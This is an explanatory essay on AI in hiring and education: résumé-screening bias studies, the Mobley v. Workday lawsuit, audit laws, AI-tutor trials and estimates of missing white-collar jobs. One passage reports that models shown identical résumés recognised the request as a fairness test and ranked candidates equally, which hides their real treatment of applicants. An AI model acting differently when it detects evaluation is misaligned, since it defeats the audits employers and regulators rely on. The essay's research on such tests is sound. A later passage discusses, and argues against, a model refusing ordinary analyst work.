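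In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), two models scored résumés under names from eight combinations of race and gender. The scores differed significantly between groups, but with 40,000 versions to score, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. When the models scored a one-sentence evaluation that one of them had written, no group did consistently worse, but the same résumé still got different scores under different names. An applicant could therefore lose a job because of their name without any group ratio changing.

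#### How the test itself can mislead

Several of these researchers found that the order in which applicants were listed mattered at least as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although that comparison is uncertain. Roy and colleagues found that swapping two résumés often changed the winner. An employer can address this in the product's design by having the model score each résumé separately or running each comparison in both orders.

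Test design can also make models appear to discriminate when they don't. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés and forbade ties, the selection ratio against Anglo applicants was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

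An obvious test can also hide bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same résumé under four names and then asked what the request had been for. The models always ranked the four candidates equal, and 89% of their answers described the request as a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers varied the résumés too, only 2% of the answers did. A vendor that relied on identical résumés would get a perfect score regardless of how its software treated real applicants.

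Even the better tests use invented résumés and simple instructions, and signal race mainly through names. Current general-purpose models probably don't reject many people because of their names, but that is weak evidence about whether a commercial product configured by an employer discriminates, or whether models discriminate against applicants over 40.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case concerns applicants over 40. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Many large companies use Workday's software to handle job applications. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected for every one. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied for one job at 12:55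 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé lists his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and he argues that software could infer his race and age from these details.

#### Can a software vendor be liable?

In the same July 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the laws against job discrimination cover employers and that it only sells software. Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed its software the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

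Lin said that if an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections would be liable, because neither took part in the decision. She also described a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so it couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and nobody would be unless the vendor counts as an agent.

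The judge dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. To win those, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

Mobley's own record is weak evidence of a disparity. Lin compared his rejections to 100 similar applicants all failing at one employer. That was enough to let the case proceed, but 100 applicants would have different résumés, whereas any weakness in Mobley's would count against him every time. Rejection is also the normal result. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). At that rate, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would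 be rejected every time. With so many applicants, this will happen to some people without any discrimination, so only figures for whole groups can show whether there is a disparity.

#### Where the case stands

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin took a step towards such figures by letting applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin reasoned that the question of whether such a system disadvantages older people has the same answer for the whole group, however much weight each employer gives the labels.

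Workday then lost two more arguments. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees in disparate-impact cases, as HR Dive reported. In June she let applicants across the country proceed with claims under California law because Workday is based in California, according to Miller (2026) in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. She also let a claim proceed over proxies such as employment gaps, which can reflect illness or disability.

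On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
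- Two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.
- Applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last argument is good, because a feature can't have caused a rejection at a company that never turned it on. But it relies on individual stories. Comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers that turned the feature on and at those that didn't would be more informative. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data handed over didn't include it. Graduation years could stand in for age, as they did in an earlier case against Google that Lin cited.

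The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. Workday told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its tools consider only job qualifications and not protected traits. That responds to the claim of intentional discrimination, which Lin has already dismissed, but software can cause a disparate impact without using protected traits.

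### Bias audits in New York and other American laws

Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has pulled back from enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the job discrimination laws, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. It relied partly on its guidance about AI, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as little priority as possible.

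New York City has required bias audits since July 2023. Every year, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. This is sensible because the audit measures the harm in the aggregate results, where it occurs.

The law sets no minimum ratio, however, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though any applicant who sued could use that figure as evidence. The audits also leave out age and disability, the grounds for two of the main claims against Workday. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit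 reports. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them.

The city hasn't enforced the law very strictly. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement relies mostly on complaints, and rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

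Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. After businesses objected, the legislature delayed the law and then replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, drops that duty and relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to ask for human review. These can help someone whose record contains a mistake, but neither the applicant nor a reviewer looking at a single file can see a disparity between groups.

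Connecticut took a simpler route. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years and let courts consider whether a company tested for bias. Keeping the data may turn out to be the most useful duty, because nobody can calculate a ratio without it.

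### EU duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The vendor will have to examine its training data for bias, document how the system works, build in logging and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database. Employers will have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. If a decision based on the software's output significantly affects an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

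These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendment that banned nudification systems also postponed them to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies comply. Vendors of hiring software will mostly assess their own products, without an outside auditor, and the Act sets no limit on selection ratios. The Act covers far more of how a company builds and runs the system than New York's law does but, unlike that law, doesn't require anyone to publish the results for each group.

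In the meantime, data protection law gives European applicants some protection by restricting decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's top court applied this restriction to a German credit agency because lenders relied so heavily on its scores. By the same reasoning, a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow could count as a decision. Lin treated Workday as an agent for a similar reason.

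### Biased recruiters and conflicting definitions of fairness

Employers often point out, with good reason, that the alternative to software is a human recruiter. In the 2004 experiment with human recruiters, White names got 50% more callbacks, a ratio of 0.67. Recruiters in the 2022 study were still more biased than most of the recent models Gao and colleagues tested. Employers can also test software on 24,000 pairs before using it, which they can't do with a recruiter.

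A fault in widely used hiring software can lead hundreds of companies to reject the same person, whereas a biased recruiter affects only one company. Having a human make the final decision does not guarantee a fair one. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI recommendations changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. An employer that relies on human oversight should check how often its recruiters overrule the software.

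Vendors also object that fairness has several meanings and they can't satisfy all of them. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group can do the job, but only 40 of 100 in another. A perfect tool would advance those 100 people, but the ratio of its selection rates, 40% to 60%, is 0.67, which is below the guideline. To advance 50 from each group, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first and accept ten unqualified people from the second. Real tools also make errors. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that when groups differ in this way, an imperfect score can't both mean the same thing for each group and be equally accurate about the qualified and unqualified people in each.

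The conflict is real, but describing it this way assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. In practice, "qualified" may mean that a candidate resembles past hires or has no gaps in employment. If a hiring criterion disadvantages one race or sex, American law requires the employer to show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. The employer's burden is lighter when the criterion disadvantages older workers.

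An employer can't adjust the scores by race or sex, because Congress banned different cut-offs on those grounds in 1991. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. It is safer to change the criteria before anyone applies. For example, if employment gaps don't predict job performance, an employer can tell the software to ignore them. This helps people who have been ill without treating any applicant differently by group.

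## Lost learning and lost jobs

Even fair hiring software would do little for a graduate if companies had stopped recruiting juniors. An employer that used to have a new analyst summarise market reports can now get what it wants from a chatbot in a minute, and the summary is accurate and lawful. A student who asks a chatbot to solve an algebra problem also gets what she wanted, but she may fail the exam because she never solved one herself. Neither response contains anything for a filter to block. Reviewing thousands of replies would at least reveal flattery, which can foster emotional dependence, but it would find no fault in correct algebra solutions.

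### The experiment in Turkish classrooms

The best-known evidence on learning comes from a Turkish high school, where *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand students. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise without AI, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with a version built as a tutor. The tutor's prompt included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes that teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints rather than answers.

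KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that both chatbots raised practice scores but neither raised exam scores.

| Compared with practising without AI | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No significant difference |

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. But GPT-4 in 2023 also got about half of the practice problems wrong, so bad explanations may have lowered some exam scores. Part of the tutor's advantage may come from having the correct solutions rather than from its hints. Today's models seldom make mistakes in school algebra, which removes one possible cause of the harm but also makes copying more rewarding.

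A company that looked only at practice results would have reported that its tutor more than doubled the number of correct answers. Asking the students wouldn't have shown that this was misleading either, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

### Trials in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and 19 universities

AI tutors have done better when teachers ran the lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Gemini's tutoring mode in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Their students' scores rose 0.26 standard deviations more than those of other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most.

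Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is this large because typical progress there is slow, at an implied 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The estimate is also imprecise because the trial had only 24 classrooms in each group, according to the AEA RCT Registry. The reported p-value implies a range of roughly 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

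Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. They randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in maths would use Khan Academy, a free practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Students mostly ignored the tutor. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as expected from earlier research on the same practice without AI.

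Nearly every student tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and contacted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises the gain of 0.14 that the researchers estimate for a full year of active participation. That figure is fair for the whole programme, but it isn't evidence that the AI tutor added anything.

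University students did better when their instructors designed the AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, where nobody could copy from a chatbot. This estimate is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pooled 14 experiments and found a small average gain in learning of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

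### What schools have to do themselves

Fairly simple changes to product design can fix some of this. A developer can give an AI tutor the correct solutions, stop it from giving them to students, and have it offer help after a mistake instead of waiting for the student to click. Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo by default in January 2026 and has since redesigned it to take part throughout practice.

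A general chatbot can't give everyone hints instead of answers, because an engineer who needs a formula has no use for them. The model also can't tell from an equation whether an engineer or a 14-year-old typed it. The company could offer a study mode, but a student who wants the answer will switch it off or open another chatbot. A tutor that gives hints therefore works best where a school chooses the software and a teacher is in the room.

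Teachers also decide what counts towards a grade. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reports on about 36,000 students in Israel. After ChatGPT appeared, grades in courses that relied mostly on take-home work rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100, relative to other courses. The more likely explanation is that a chatbot did some of the work, though the students may have learned more. A classroom exam measures what students can do alone and gives them a reason to practise without copying, but it takes up lesson time and can't replace a long research essay.

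In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on student use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. A district can enforce such a rule on its own laptops and networks, but not at home, where students do the take-home work that is easiest to copy.

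New York's age limit does not fit the evidence well. The Turkish students who lost ground were in high school, which the city's ban does not cover, while the Tennessee students who made small gains while using a restricted tutor were in middle school. A ban on plain chatbots during maths practice, with an exception for tutors that a teacher supervises, would match the trials better. But a simple ban is easier to explain and enforce, and it gives schools time to change how they assess students.

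### How researchers counted 1.5 million missing jobs

Students who do learn the material may still find fewer junior jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, explain that the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend, which would have led to about 33.4 million white-collar jobs by now, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million.

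White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Researchers say the fall came mostly from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar jobs would otherwise have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, the estimate would fall by about 1.1 million. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* gives a figure twice as large by extending the 2015 to 2019 growth rate for a somewhat different group of industries. The two totals differ this much even though both come from Burning Glass, where Levanon is chief economist.

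Neither method isolates AI's effect, because the gap reflects everything that changed after 2019. The November report itself names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Levanon replies that white-collar employment had returned to its earlier trend by late 2022 and then fell increasingly far behind it, though output kept growing. The technology industry, best known for overhiring during the pandemic, accounts for less than a tenth of Levanon's gap.

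That pattern fits AI, but it would also fit companies moving office work abroad. White-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. AI is therefore a much more plausible cause of the recent part of the gap than of its beginning.

### Economists who read the figures differently

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month. An economist quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) explains that with an ageing workforce and less immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed. This weakens any estimate that extends a trend from years when the workforce was growing faster. Slower workforce growth doesn't explain why office jobs shrank while others grew. Part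 of the explanation may come from Hiring Lab (2026), which expects retirements to leave gaps in fields such as health and manufacturing while many graduates keep looking for office work. If so, graduates could struggle to find work even without AI.

White-collar hiring may also be recovering. Professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs first reported for October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), although statisticians have since revised the figures for recent months down. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies reached their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, where many people expected AI to do the most damage. A couple of good months can't close a gap of 1.5 million, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse.

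AI may be affecting pay rather than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. In the occupations most exposed to AI, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was steepest among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so AI may explain less of the fall than the paper suggests.

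Studies of young workers disagree as well. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* finds from a government survey that the number of 22- to 27-year-olds in the most exposed jobs has held steady since October 2022, while firms have added experienced staff. Young people's job prospects may well have worsened either way, but if RBC is right, the decline wouldn't show up as layoffs. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) describes AI's direct role as debated and says that the data needed to track it don't yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

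### Why one company's restraint would change little

If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse work that a junior analyst might do, Claude would have to turn away analysts as well as the managers who no longer hire them, because both ask for the same kinds of summaries. The managers could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini the same day, or run an open-weight model a few months behind the leading ones. Anthropic would lose customers, and hardly any graduates would get jobs as a result.

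Coordination among all the large developers would have more effect, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on what they won't sell. Such an agreement would also deprive everyone of the benefits, including small charities that could never afford an analyst. No developer can see the harm from its own records, because the jobs are lost through many managers each deciding not to fill a post, and the loss appears only in national statistics.

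### Retraining, wage insurance, taxes and first jobs

RAISE US has more than $500 million to test remedies, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That is about $330 for each missing job, enough to pay for pilots but not for a national programme. The group was founded by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana. Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem, according to *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). The group's main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which would rather see workers retrained than pay a tax on AI. That preference could bias the group's reports on which remedies work.

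Retraining is the most popular idea, but its record is mixed. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) found that funding for training in a large federal experiment did not noticeably raise job seekers' earnings within two and a half years. Courses that prepare people for particular jobs in one industry have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%, but the programmes screened applicants carefully and may not work as well for everybody. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only one in seven could move with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential, so states could help some people by dropping requirements that serve little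 purpose.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. A US programme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade covered half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself. This is good evidence that wage insurance helps older workers who lose their jobs, but it can't help a 22-year-old who has never had a wage to insure. According to the November report, most of the missing workers were never hired.

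Tax changes could encourage hiring. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%, which encourages companies to automate even when a machine is barely better than a worker. In their model, a better balance between the two rates would raise employment by about 4%. Nobody has tested this in a real economy, and a tax on AI alone would be hard to define because almost every program contains some AI. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Past public employment schemes have seldom helped people get ordinary jobs afterwards, though that matters less if the new jobs are permanent and useful.

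Support for first jobs fits the problem best. Sweden roughly halved the payroll tax on workers aged 26 and under between 2007 and 2009. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, and that the gains outlasted the tax cut. It was expensive because the state also subsidised many young people whom employers would have hired anyway. The subsidy could be cheaper if it went only to firms that increased their number of junior staff. A poor start is costly too. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first and took up to ten years to catch up.

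### The objection that every new technology does this

One argument is that lost practice and lost jobs are a normal result of technological progress, and that calling them AI harms encourages governments to block useful tools. Calculators made people worse at long division, and spreadsheets replaced many bookkeepers. Nobody regulated either as a dangerous product, and most people are better off with them.

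The objection is right about blame. A company that sells an accurate summary hasn't wronged the analyst its customer didn't hire, so lawsuits and fines make little sense here. But governments have long dealt with the ordinary harms of progress through programs such as unemployment insurance and public schools. Those harms can be large. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when firms cut back were still earning about 25% less several years later.

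The comparison with calculators also works only for skills that people no longer need. Schools let students use calculators once they understand arithmetic, and they can likewise decide which work students should first learn to do without AI. The Turkish students lost some of what the lesson was meant to teach them, and many didn't notice.

It would be a mistake to limit job support to people who can show that AI harmed them. The American programme for workers hurt by trade made them prove that they had lost their jobs to imports, but nobody could prove that AI was the reason an employer never advertised a vacancy. Wage insurance and first-job subsidies can go to anyone who loses work or can't find a first job, whatever the cause. That costs more, but governments can then help people without first settling how many of the 1.5 million jobs were lost to AI.
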